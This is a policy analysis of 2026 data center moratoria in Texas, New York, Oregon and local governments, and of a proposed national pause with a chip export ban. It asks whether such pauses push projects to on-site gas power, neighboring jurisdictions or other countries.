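Counts of proposed plants don't show whether the order pushed data centers off the grid. The Environmental Integrity Project listed 31 gas plants for Texas data centers in its July 1 report and had found at least eight more by August 19, according to Shelley. But two-thirds of that period came before the order, and the additional plants may include older proposals that the group had previously missed.

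Proposals were already increasing so fast that a moderate switch to off-grid power would be hard to see. Global Energy Monitor counted 40 GW of Texas gas projects meant to power data centers directly in January 2026, and Martos reported 77 GW by midyear. At that rate, developers would have added about 10 GW in any seven weeks without a pause. If a tenth of the 49.8 GW that BloombergNEF counted had switched, the increase would have been about 15 GW. An unusually busy month for announcements could produce the same difference. Nationally, planned on-site capacity did not clearly grow faster after August.

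Seven weeks is also a short time to change a project. Before applying for a permit, a developer has to find generators, arrange a gas supply, redesign the site and calculate its emissions. Misae's case shows that a developer with engines on order and a finished design could have applied and received a permit before September 21. One starting from nothing in August could not have got far, and a plant as large as Project Matador would have needed about six months for the permit alone. So the lack of a visible surge is some evidence against a rush by developers who already had equipment, but it is weak evidence about slower decisions.

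Most developers also had little reason to hurry. On August 20, ERCOT said Batch Zero would resume in mid-December, so the open-ended pause became a delay of about four and a half months. BloombergNEF estimated the pause could cost data centers up to $8 billion in revenue by early 2027. Spread over 49.8 GW, that is up to about $160 million per gigawatt, roughly a tenth of the cost of building a gigawatt of gas generation. The average is low because most of the projects would not have opened by early 2027 even without the pause.

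The delay would cost far more for a site ready to open. Based on Thomas's revenue figures, the site would lose $3.7 billion to $4.5 billion per gigawatt over four and a half months without power, more than twice the cost of a gas plant. But an owner could avoid that loss only by getting a plant running before December, and few could do that without generators already at hand.

Even if a project did switch to off-grid power, the change could be missed, because fully off-grid projects do not appear in ERCOT's queue. A researcher would have to match projects that left the queue with new air permits. The gas plants for Vantage's data center in San Antonio belong to another company, VoltaGrid, and TCEQ treats them as separate sources, so a search under the data center's name could miss them.

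### The permit pause and the 35 actions

On September 21, Abbott told TCEQ to issue no permits to data centers until ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board finished their audits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reported that the agency would have to consider the audits' findings in later decisions. The order closed most of the gap that the grid freeze had left for off-grid projects, including those outside ERCOT's area, because their gas plants needed air permits. It also kept developers who still lacked an air permit from following Abbott's advice to build their own power plants.

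TCEQ did not stop work completely. Public Citizen and FracTracker, a group that monitors the oil and gas industry, found 35 permitting actions for data center projects in the following weeks. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, gives the breakdown:

| Action after September 21 | Number |
|---|---|
| Fast-tracked an application or assigned an engineer | 14 |
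| Approved stormwater coverage | 11 |
| Certified emissions estimates | 7 |
| Issued public notice | 3 |

Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause covered approvals, not the processing of applications, and that "No permits have been approved." That is a fair answer for the 17 cases in which TCEQ assigned staff, sped up a review or issued a notice, but not for the stormwater approvals, which developers need before they clear and grade a large site.

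TCEQ's interim director told Abbott on October 19 that staff were screening applications and had paused the ones the order covered. The next day, a spokesman said the agency had suspended the stormwater permits Public Citizen had identified, according to Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*. TCEQ then shut down its whole electronic filing system and required paper applications so staff could review each one. The automated system had apparently been approving projects without anyone checking whether they were data centers.

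The list of actions includes no final TCEQ approval of a large gas plant during the pause. The agency's lapses mostly let developers prepare sites or move ahead in the queue for a later decision. Developers who had secured air permits before September 21 were in a better position because the order covered only permits the agency had yet to issue.

### Permits resume before the audit reports

TCEQ resumed normal reviews in mid-November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT had not yet published its findings. Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen objected that TCEQ was issuing permits without sharing the results with communities or explaining how it would use them. Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's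 Pause* (2026), citing Politico, reports that one of the first approvals was an air permit for a $24 billion data center at the South Texas launch site of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

The audit's outcome was still unknown in early December. ERCOT plans to report on December 10, and the utility commission will discuss the findings on December 17. For Batch Zero, ERCOT is checking that each developer controls its site, has ordered equipment and has posted financial security. Staff are also visiting the projects closest to opening. ERCOT will disqualify projects that fail these checks, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT had planned to run similar checks later in the process even without Abbott's order.

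The answers on community impacts will be less reliable. State regulators conceded in August that they had no explicit authority over matters such as water and noise and would rely on voluntary statements from developers, according to *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (Warner and Thornton, 2026). The audit's answers about on-site generation could still be the best evidence so far of a switch to on-site power, if ERCOT publishes them by project and researchers can compare them with the same developers' plans from before August.

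Since mid-November, Texas has again been processing air permits while large data centers wait to connect to the grid. This second gap may last longer than the first because Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election, has promised to keep data center approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws. If her pause covers only the grid, developers will have more time and more reason to move to on-site power. If it also covers air permits, developers who want to build soon will have to look outside Texas.

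## New York and the local pauses: do projects move next door?

New York started by pausing environmental permits, which Texas did not do until September. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the country's first statewide pause on large data centers. The order required the Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing discretionary permits for building or expanding any data center that uses, or could use, 50 MW or more. New York borders five states, so developers have plenty of alternatives nearby, and those facing only a town or county pause have even more.

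### What Executive Order 62 stops

The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide review of how data centers affect energy demand, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. Hochul expects the review to take about a year, but the order sets no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). In *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, Kosek and Lee (2026) read the order as requiring the review within 12 months, though they also call one year a target.

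The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). It also exempts applications that the agency had judged complete before July 14. Local zoning and building permits continue, as do state approvals that involve no discretion, such as registrations and coverage under existing general permits for water discharges.

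A developer can't easily escape the order by building a gas plant, because the pause can cover air permits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026). Having another company own the plant may not help either, because the agency can require any applicant to state in writing whether its project relates to building or operating a data center. Kosek and Lee think this requirement greatly extends the order's reach. It is less clear whether the pause applies to an independent plant that sells only some of its power to a data center, since the pause itself covers permits for constructing or expanding the data center.

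The order does not pause grid connections, so a project of any size could go ahead if it bought all its power from the grid and needed no discretionary state permit. Few campuses with large banks of diesel engines are likely to qualify. By contrast, the August freeze in Texas stopped grid connections but did not restrict off-grid gas plants. In the formula for harm avoided, *s* (the share that switches to its own power) should therefore be close to zero in New York. But any projects that go ahead will add demand to a grid that already had connection requests from nearly 12 GW of data centers in May.

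### Splitting a project, and the 20 MW bill

Executive Order 62 counts everything on the same or adjoining sites toward the 50 MW threshold, so a developer can't avoid it by putting two 40 MW buildings side by side. Opening at 40 MW with equipment for 80 MW would not avoid the threshold either, because the order counts the power a site could consume. But a developer could still build a smaller project or use several sites a few miles apart. Davis Polk advises clients to consider whether they can restructure their projects to stay below 50 MW.

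A developer that wants to build 150 MW could build 49 MW now and wait to build the rest, so the pause would delay about two-thirds of the project. If it instead split the project across four separate sites of 37.5 MW, the pause would not delay any of it. With a 20 MW threshold, it would need at least eight sites, each with its own land, power connection and local approval. Splitting would be more practical for a service that answers users than for a large training run, which needs its chips close together.

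The legislature set a 20 MW threshold in the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which it passed on June 4. Assembly member Anna Kelles defends the lower figure in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, arguing that data centers below 50 MW can still have significant economic and environmental effects. The table draws mainly on DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

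| | Executive Order 62 | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | In force | Unsigned |
| Size paused | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
| Length | Until the state finishes its review | One year |
| Projects let through | Applications judged complete before July 14 | Projects already under construction |
| Lasting rules | Agencies study options | Renewable energy, labor standards and payments to host communities |

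The bill is stricter than the order in some respects but not all. A half-built data center that still needs a state permit could continue under the bill but might have to stop under the order. However, the bill would stop a project with a complete application if construction had not started.

The bill also includes permanent requirements, including that large data centers get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, according to Burns (2026) in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact*. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill had not yet reached Hochul's desk in early December. If she signs it and the one-year pause starts then, it will last until about December 2027, five months beyond her own target.

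### How much New York stopped

The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). A campus planned in Troup County, Georgia, would cost $9.7 billion and use nearly 600 MW. At that price, $10 billion would pay for roughly 620 MW, or about 5% of the data center capacity seeking grid connections in New York. Most of the other projects seeking connections were probably too early in development for the order to affect them immediately, and many may never be built.

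The $10 billion is the amount the order halted, not the amount that left the state. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need to relocate their facilities. But the firm gave that advice within weeks of the order, too early to know what its clients would do.

Pennsylvania is an obvious alternative to New York. It has gas, power lines and former industrial sites, and it offers faster permits and tax incentives to data centers that meet its standards. Its courts do not allow local governments to impose moratoria. But *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026), an essay published on Truth on the Market, cites a July poll in which 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed having an AI data center in their community.

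Moving a data center from upstate New York to Pennsylvania might raise carbon emissions less than a comparison of the two grids suggests. Upstate New York gets most of its electricity from dams and nuclear plants, while Pennsylvania relies heavily on gas. But the dams and nuclear plants would run anyway, so a new data center in New York would mostly make gas plants run more. The relative harm of relocated capacity, h_m, could therefore be close to 1 for carbon.

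### City and county pauses

*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) counted at least 222 local pauses across 30 states by the end of April 2026. About 207 mention data centers, and the rest cover other uses such as solar farms and battery storage. Local governments adopted 59 of the pauses in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. Ohio had the most, with 35, followed by Michigan with 34 (including some that were only proposed) and Georgia with 24. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centers.

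The median pause in Bommarito's survey lasts a year, and the middle half last between six months and a year. Some are much longer. Marshall County, Indiana, adopted a two-year pause that also covers solar farms, batteries and carbon capture. Many pauses are loosely written:

- 59% of the 348 texts that Bommarito analyzed do not define the use they restrict. A developer might avoid such a pause by calling a data center a "technology campus", or officials might apply it to an ordinary office's server closet.
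- 77% contain no exemptions, even for projects that already have approval. This raises the risk that a landowner will sue.
- Only 13.5% end automatically when the local government adopts permanent rules, if that happens before the scheduled end date.

On-site turbines don't help a developer get around a pause on land-use approvals, so the main side effect of local pauses is relocation. Developers have plenty of other places to go. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, and fewer than 1% of them appear in Bommarito's survey, though far fewer than 39,000 have enough land, power and fiber for a large campus.

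Neighboring communities may adopt pauses too. Pittsfield and Howell townships in Michigan paused data centers in November 2025, and about 30 other communities in the state had adopted or considered pauses by April. An official in Northville said the city had seen what was happening in surrounding communities and wanted to "be proactive". In Georgia, at least 23 other local governments adopted pauses after Douglas County did in March 2025.

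Bommarito argues that relocation contributes to this spread. When one place blocks a developer, the developer looks at the next one, and residents there demand a pause too. Around Detroit and Atlanta, this has created what Bommarito calls "regional dead zones", where developers would have to go much farther than the next county to avoid a pause.

Virginia and Pennsylvania do not let local governments impose moratoria, and West Virginia bans local moratoria on data centers specifically. Loudoun County, Virginia, the center of the world's largest data center market, instead changed its zoning in 2025 so that developers no longer have an automatic right to build data centers in key industrial areas and must apply for special approval.

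### What happened to particular projects

Several projects in Bommarito's survey show what can happen after a local pause. The outcomes are as of April 2026.

| Place | Project | Local pause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howell Township, Michigan | $1 billion campus backed by Meta | Six months | Developer withdrew its rezoning request |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | Campus of a million square feet | 100 days | County extended the pause to June 2026 |
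| Coweta County, Georgia | Project Sail, about $17 billion | 180 days | County adopted permanent rules |
| Troup County, Georgia | Project West, $9.7 billion | 90 days | Pause apparently expired without new rules |

The developer withdrew only in Howell. Bommarito tracked the pauses rather than the companies, so it is unclear whether that developer found another site. In Coweta and Troup counties, a developer that had kept its land could apply again once the pause ended. None of the four cases includes a documented move to a neighboring community, but they are too few and too recent to show that such moves are rare.

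When a data center is planned near a place that has paused them, the pause did not necessarily push it there. The City of Saline, Michigan, adopted a pause, and in neighboring Saline Township the utility DTE won approval to supply a 1,383 MW data center. Bommarito reports no evidence that the city pushed the project into the township.

Bommarito also does not estimate how often developers move next door. Researchers could estimate this with the method Fell and Maniloff used for power plants, comparing applications in counties beside a pause with those in similar counties farther away. But local pauses tend to follow a burst of proposals, which might have spread to neighboring counties even without a pause. If those neighbors also adopt pauses, the displaced projects may go farther away, and a comparison of nearby counties would miss them.

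### Lost investment or relocated investment?

Business groups warned that the pause could hurt New York (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York State*). Depp argues that demand for computing remains after a government blocks a data center, so the facility "simply goes elsewhere". The community then loses the investment, the tax revenue and any say over the project's design, but may still pay part of the regional grid's costs.

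Depp's essay argues that pauses push projects elsewhere, but it names no project that moved because of one. It also warns that moratoria cancel investments and make computing capacity scarcer. These two main objections are in tension, because total capacity would not fall if every blocked data center reopened elsewhere at the same size. Both could be partly right if some projects move and others collapse, but in that case a pause does reduce computing capacity.

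The essay's stronger argument is that a pause could strengthen the biggest technology companies, even if their critics support it. Large companies can wait, lobby or build in another state, while a small developer may run out of money. Depp would instead require deposits, proof that developers control their sites, and payment for any grid upgrades they need. Those rules would remove speculative projects but not serious ones, so they would be a poor substitute for a pause meant to slow AI.

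The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* proposes wider pauses to address relocation. The institute also points out that a new data center can raise bills for every customer of the same utility, so a city's pause does little to protect its residents from higher bills if the project moves only a few miles.

The carbon pricing evidence supports the institute's argument that wider coverage reduces displacement. A state pause prevents a developer from moving between two towns in the same state. But the developer could still build across the state line, sometimes close enough to serve the same data center, as xAI's power plant in Southaven does. A regional pause would better limit such moves, though several states would have to agree on what to pause and for how long.

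### Oregon's pause

In October 2026, Oregon became another state to pause environmental permits. Governor Tina Kotek had earlier closed state property to new data center projects until July 1, 2027, according to *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027* (Porter, 2026). This had little immediate effect because no state agency was considering a data center on its land.

Kotek went much further in her letter of October 9, telling regulators to stop approving air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. They must also stop processing requests from cities and counties to renew or change wastewater permits to accommodate data centers, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). Otherwise, a developer might have avoided needing its own water permit by sending its wastewater through a city's system.

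The pause could hold up a large Amazon data center proposed in Boardman, which still needs an air permit, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium on New Data* (2026). Amazon said the order would halt billions of dollars in planned investment and eliminate thousands of construction jobs. Oregon would lose that investment and those jobs whether Amazon canceled the project or built it in Washington, so the warning is little help in judging whether projects move. If Amazon waits and resumes in July, much of the investment and work would only be delayed.

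Kotek has said she can't order a full moratorium without the legislature, which next meets in January. Like Hochul, she used the permits her administration controls.

### Nine states and 41% of planned capacity

New York, Oregon and Texas acted separately, but the November 2026 elections made simultaneous pauses across much of the country more likely. In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) counted nine states with a governor or governor-elect who had imposed or promised a pause. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned data centers, or 41% of the national total, though some of that capacity is in states where a pause has only been promised.

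| State | Planned capacity | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 88.4 GW | Grid freeze due to end in mid-December; permit pause already over; governor-elect promises a new pause |
| Ohio | 21.9 GW | No statewide pause; governor-elect backs a conditional one |
| Georgia | 20.2 GW | No statewide pause; governor-elect wants to pause all new construction |
| The other six, including New York | 28.1 GW | New York's order in force |

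Texas, Ohio and Georgia have 82% of the capacity in the nine states, so the 41% figure depends mostly on what their new governors do after taking office in January. Ohio's Amy Acton has not said whether she would act by executive order, and Republicans control both chambers of the legislature. In Texas, Republicans still control the state Senate. If they disagree with Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa over new laws, her pause could last longer than she intends.

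The promises also differ on self-generation. Acton's conditions for lifting a pause include data centers bringing their own energy, which could encourage more gas plants. But Thomas expects new governors to use their influence over air permits to delay or block some on-site gas plants.

If all nine states did pause, developers would find it harder to move than when New York acted alone. Thomas's figures imply about 387 GW of planned capacity nationwide. Moving half of New York's 12 GW would increase the other states' planned capacity by less than 2%, while moving half of the nine states' capacity would increase the remaining states' by about 35%. Developers won't build all of that capacity, but the receiving states would still face far more competition for power, equipment and workers.

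The risk of another pause also makes moving less attractive. Lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the industry's real worry was the precedent New York set (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). But only two of the statewide pause bills introduced by July, those in Maine and New York, had reached a governor, and neither had become law.

The earlier comparison between moving and waiting can include this risk. A developer moves if the cost *C* is less than (1 − d)·V, where *V* is the project's value and *d* is the share that survives the wait. If there is a probability *p* that the new state will impose a similar pause, the condition becomes:

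C < (1 − p)(1 − d)·V

In the earlier example of a long pause, moving cost $150 million and saved $300 million. If the new state has a 50% chance of pausing too, the expected saving falls to $150 million, which only covers the cost of moving.

Oregon's pause ends in July 2027, and Hochul expects New York's to end around then. If the new governors' pauses also last only until their legislatures finish work in 2027, a developer may be better off keeping its site than starting again in another state. Simultaneous pauses could therefore cause more delay and less relocation than the same pauses imposed one after another.

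Pausing new projects would also take time to limit total computing. Thomas counts 56.7 GW of data centers under construction nationwide, which are less exposed to the promised pauses. S&P Global's forecast for on-site power implies that North American data center demand will grow by roughly 18 to 26 GW a year through 2030. At that rate, the sites under construction could accommodate two to three years of growth, including chips meant for stopped projects. To slow computing sooner, states would have to delay those sites too, as Texas did when it stopped 17 large sites from starting to draw power.

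## A national pause: would AI development move abroad?

Under a pause covering the whole United States, developers couldn't move to a friendlier state, so any that wanted to keep building would have to go abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for such a pause on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with nine cosponsors on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both bills would also ban exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which the sponsors hope would keep AI development from moving overseas.

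The November elections improved the bill's prospects. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and on November 17 a group of House members and members-elect called for a vote on it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Hawley, a Republican senator, has also called for a national moratorium. But President Trump's administration wants more data centers, and he could veto the bill. The current version will lapse in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

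### What the bill would halt

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data center. Because the bill covers continued construction, it would stop every project that meets its definition among the 56.7 GW of American data centers already being built. Most of the state pauses promised so far would do little to stop those projects.

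Existing data centers could keep running. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", which could mean anything from adding a building to replacing old chips with new ones. If it includes replacing chips, American computing capacity would stay close to its current level. Otherwise, companies could raise capacity for years by putting better chips in their existing buildings.

A site can count as an AI data center in two ways:

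- A company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". The bill sets no minimum size for this test and doesn't define the phrase.
- It can draw more than 20 MW, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has liquid cooling for its hardware.

Racks of ordinary servers usually draw less than 20 kilowatts, while Nvidia's recent AI racks draw more than 100. But Nat Purser points out in Asterisk that some cloud and corporate data centers would also meet the second test. AI accounted for only about a quarter of data center work in 2025. Splitting a project would be harder than under New York's order, because the first test could apply to a small site. A developer might still argue that an 18 MW site does not operate "at scale".

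The bill does not mention generators. Its definition covers buildings, equipment and "other stationary items" on connected sites under common control, so a gas plant that the developer owns would probably count. A plant that another company owns might not, and trailer-mounted turbines would raise the same question as in Southaven of whether they are stationary. This makes little difference for new projects, since a ban on construction stops a data center whatever powers it. In the formula for harm avoided, *s* (the share that switches to its own power) would be close to zero, so the main side effect would be relocation abroad.

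Supporters of a national pause disagree about self-generation. Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a separate bill in February that would require data centers to have their own power source, according to Newsweek.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met conditions that go beyond AI safety. The government would have to approve AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they would need local consent and union labor.

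An open-ended pause gives developers a strong reason to leave. If a $1 billion project would keep only 30% of its value through the wait, then by the earlier comparison, moving is better than waiting whenever it costs less than $700 million.

### The export ban

The bill's export ban is meant to remove the incentive to move abroad. From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to block shipments of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without comparable laws. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage, including shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a country. A developer could still find land and power in Malaysia but would struggle to get the hardware for a data center there.

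The sponsors say this would stop a global race to build dangerous AI, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). If there is a 90% chance that the developer in the example can't get chips abroad, moving pays only if it costs less than $70 million:

C < (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.3) × $1 billion = $70 million

Probably no country has laws comparable to everything on the bill's list. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than most places, but it doesn't require government approval of every AI product before release. The export ban would therefore apply to nearly every country at first, including America's allies. The bill defines an AI data center only for the construction pause, so it is unclear whether the ban would also block servers for large cloud sites abroad.

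Allies could regain access by passing similar laws. Purser objects that many of the conditions have nothing to do with AI safety, and that the United States would use its influence over chips to impose its labor and environmental priorities on unwilling partners.

The ban also requires other countries to have comparable laws, but they don't have to pause construction. If Britain met every condition before Congress did, it could import chips and build as much as it liked while American construction remained paused. People who mainly want strict rules for AI companies might welcome that, but those who want less computing in total would see it as displacement.

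Chip suppliers would lose most of their market almost immediately, since they could not supply new chips to new American data centers or to most foreign ones. They would also have to find out how customers planned to use ordinary parts such as network switches, because the ban depends on the end use.

Another difficulty is that Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and many of them never enter the United States. Existing controls reach these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made abroad with American technology. That rule still applies worldwide to advanced computing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The bill doesn't say whether its ban would reach as far. If it did, Taiwanese factories would have to stop supplying AI data centers in Taiwan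 until the island passed comparable laws. The United States would need help enforcing the ban from the same governments it was penalizing, including those of South Korea, which makes memory chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

### Are chips more like uranium or concrete?

Purser compares the bill with nuclear nonproliferation, which has worked fairly well because weapons programs need rare materials that governments can control. A data center needs land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and only the chips are comparably scarce. Purser therefore expects a pause to slow growth somewhat but not to stop AI development. Facilities would open in places with weaker environmental standards, and the United States would lose the influence that comes from hosting them.

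But the export ban targets chips, the one input that Purser agrees governments can limit. Her essay recommends aggressive chip controls, separate from the bill's other conditions. She disagrees with the sponsors mostly about what to demand in exchange for chips. She also thinks American leverage is slowly eroding, because long-running controls push China to make its own chips and use them more efficiently. This would undermine a two-year pause less than a ten-year one, but the bill could easily last longer than its sponsors intend.

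In *Press Play To Continue*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that even people who fear catastrophe from AI should oppose the bill. Leicht considers current conditions for AI development unusually good because democracies control most of the supply chain, several private companies compete at the frontier, and a shortage of computing power keeps progress gradual enough for governments to respond. If the United States stopped alone, Leicht expects chips, money and researchers to move elsewhere, outside democratic control. A single country that refused to cooperate could become a haven for AI development.

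That last claim is too strong for the first few years, because a haven would need both a willing government and a supply of advanced chips. It becomes more plausible with time. Leicht argues that the export ban cannot stop supply chains from gradually moving out of American reach, or foreign companies from pooling the chips they already own.

China poses the hardest problem for the bill's sponsors. The pause would not apply there, and although an export ban could deny China American chips, it also makes its own. A freeze on construction might also delay American AI for much less time than the freeze lasted, because companies could shift computing from customers to research, improve their methods, and prepare power supplies for when building resumed. If a one-year freeze delayed the best American models by only a few months, it would give little extra time for safety work while still letting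 Chinese rivals catch up. The bill's halt on upgrades would make the delay longer, especially if the halt covered chips.

The sponsors reply that some industry leaders would slow down if others did, citing Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Both made their support depend on other countries slowing down too, so their statements support a coordinated pause more than a pause in the United States alone.

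Many pause advocates agree and want a treaty. Barnett's plan for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would rely on the small number of chip factories and their suppliers to make an agreement enforceable. Leicht accepts that such a treaty is technically possible but doubts that the United States has enough goodwill among allies, or enough power over China, to get one quickly. The Sanders bill has no provision for negotiating one. Its export ban gives countries that depend on American chips a reason to pass similar laws, but a country with its own chips has less reason to do so. After pausing on its own, the United States could also no longer offer to stop building if China did.

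Leicht's more immediate worry is that Congress would pass the pause without the export ban. Most of the coalition cares about bills, jobs or pollution at home, and the ban would anger chipmakers and allies. The reported speeches on November 17 partly support this concern. Representative Jim McGovern criticized the White House's approach to AI, but Representative Chellie Pingree spoke about energy prices, the grid, and air and water.

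### Four years of chip controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to limit AI development there. Chinese companies responded partly by moving their computing to other countries, where they legally rented American chips. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, reports that Chinese firms came to dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing. Chinese internet companies also built data centers there.

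In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as well on benchmarks as Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department then began listing the countries where Chinese firms rented chips and those where black markets moved chips into China.

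Smuggling is harder to measure than renting because both sides hide it. The Commerce Department was still working out which countries had black markets almost four years after the controls began. Mustaffa reports that in November the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips that may have reached China, and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

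American policy has also been inconsistent. Trump cleared sales to China of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip that his own officials say was being smuggled. The conditions for such sales (Federal Register, 2026) cap shipments of a product to China at half the volume shipped for use in the United States. A national pause would cut American purchases and so lower this cap as well, even if Congress dropped the export ban.

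The Commerce Department moved to control rented computing on November 16, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that provides a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

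The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, is rated at about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. With their servers and cooling, they would draw only around 1 MW. Linked data centers count together, so it is hard to spread a large training run over several small sites. A company could perhaps still serve its users from many small sites that aren't linked. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops and social media, don't need a license.

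The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt if suppliers file monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

Critics of a pause can point out that displaced computing went abroad for years before the government closed this gap. Chinese companies rushed to secure capacity just before the rule, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on November 12. The Sanders bill would leave a similar gap, because its export ban covers hardware but doesn't mention rented computing. Data centers in a country that met the bill's conditions could import chips and rent them to customers in countries that didn't.

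Supporters can point to what followed the rule. By December 1, Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Malaysia told its data centers not to serve the blacklisted companies. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. That is one anonymous estimate made within days of the rule, but Johor's own limits on water and power have never had an effect that large.

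Chip controls can therefore quickly stop construction in another country when the US government enforces them and the host country cooperates. They worked poorly against renting computing power for four years, mainly because the government had not restricted it. The Commerce Department's legal powers were also an obstacle because they center on the movement of goods, and in August it was unclear whether they covered cloud computing. The House has passed a bill to grant that authority. Lawmakers are also trying to add more chip controls to the annual defense bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

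Current export rules would do little to stop American companies from moving AI development abroad during a pause. An American developer can still send advanced chips to its own data center in Johor without one of the new licenses. If Chinese customers give up their sites there, American companies could respond to a national pause without an export ban by taking over those sites, which already have power contracts.

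### How much could other countries build?

A pause would stop most of the growth in North American data center demand. S&P Global's forecast implies that, without a pause, demand would grow by roughly 18 to 26 GW a year. The table shows how long North America would take, at that pace, to add the capacity now planned or under construction in some likely destinations. It combines the Cushman & Wakefield figures for Johor and Thailand with a Middle East forecast cited by Purser and a Malaysian minister's total reported by Mustaffa.

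| Destination | Capacity | Equivalent North American growth |
|---|---|---|
| Johor, under construction in mid-2026 | 0.6 GW | 1–2 weeks |
| Thailand, under construction in mid-2026 | 0.9 GW | About 2 weeks |
| Middle East, growth forecast over five years | 2.3 GW | 5–7 weeks |
| Malaysia, maximum demand of 117 data centers | 23.5 GW | 11–16 months |

The Malaysian total is much less reliable than the others. It counts the power that data centers might eventually draw, and it exceeds the peak demand on Peninsular Malaysia's grid, which was about 20 GW in 2024. Some companies reserve far more power than they expect to use. One of Mustaffa's sources said operators signed large electricity deals to fix the price, with half of the capacity meant for Chinese clients. Satariano and Wu (2026) report in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* that data centers are already straining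 Malaysia's resources.

The Gulf has more money, land and gas. Purser cites a forecast that Middle Eastern capacity will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. That looks low, given that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Saudi Arabia has set aside $40 billion for AI.

All these plans assume that the United States keeps building. A pause would free up customers and equipment for projects abroad. Canceled American orders would shorten the long wait for gas turbines elsewhere. Transformers and specialist construction crews could also go abroad, and chips could too unless the United States banned their export.

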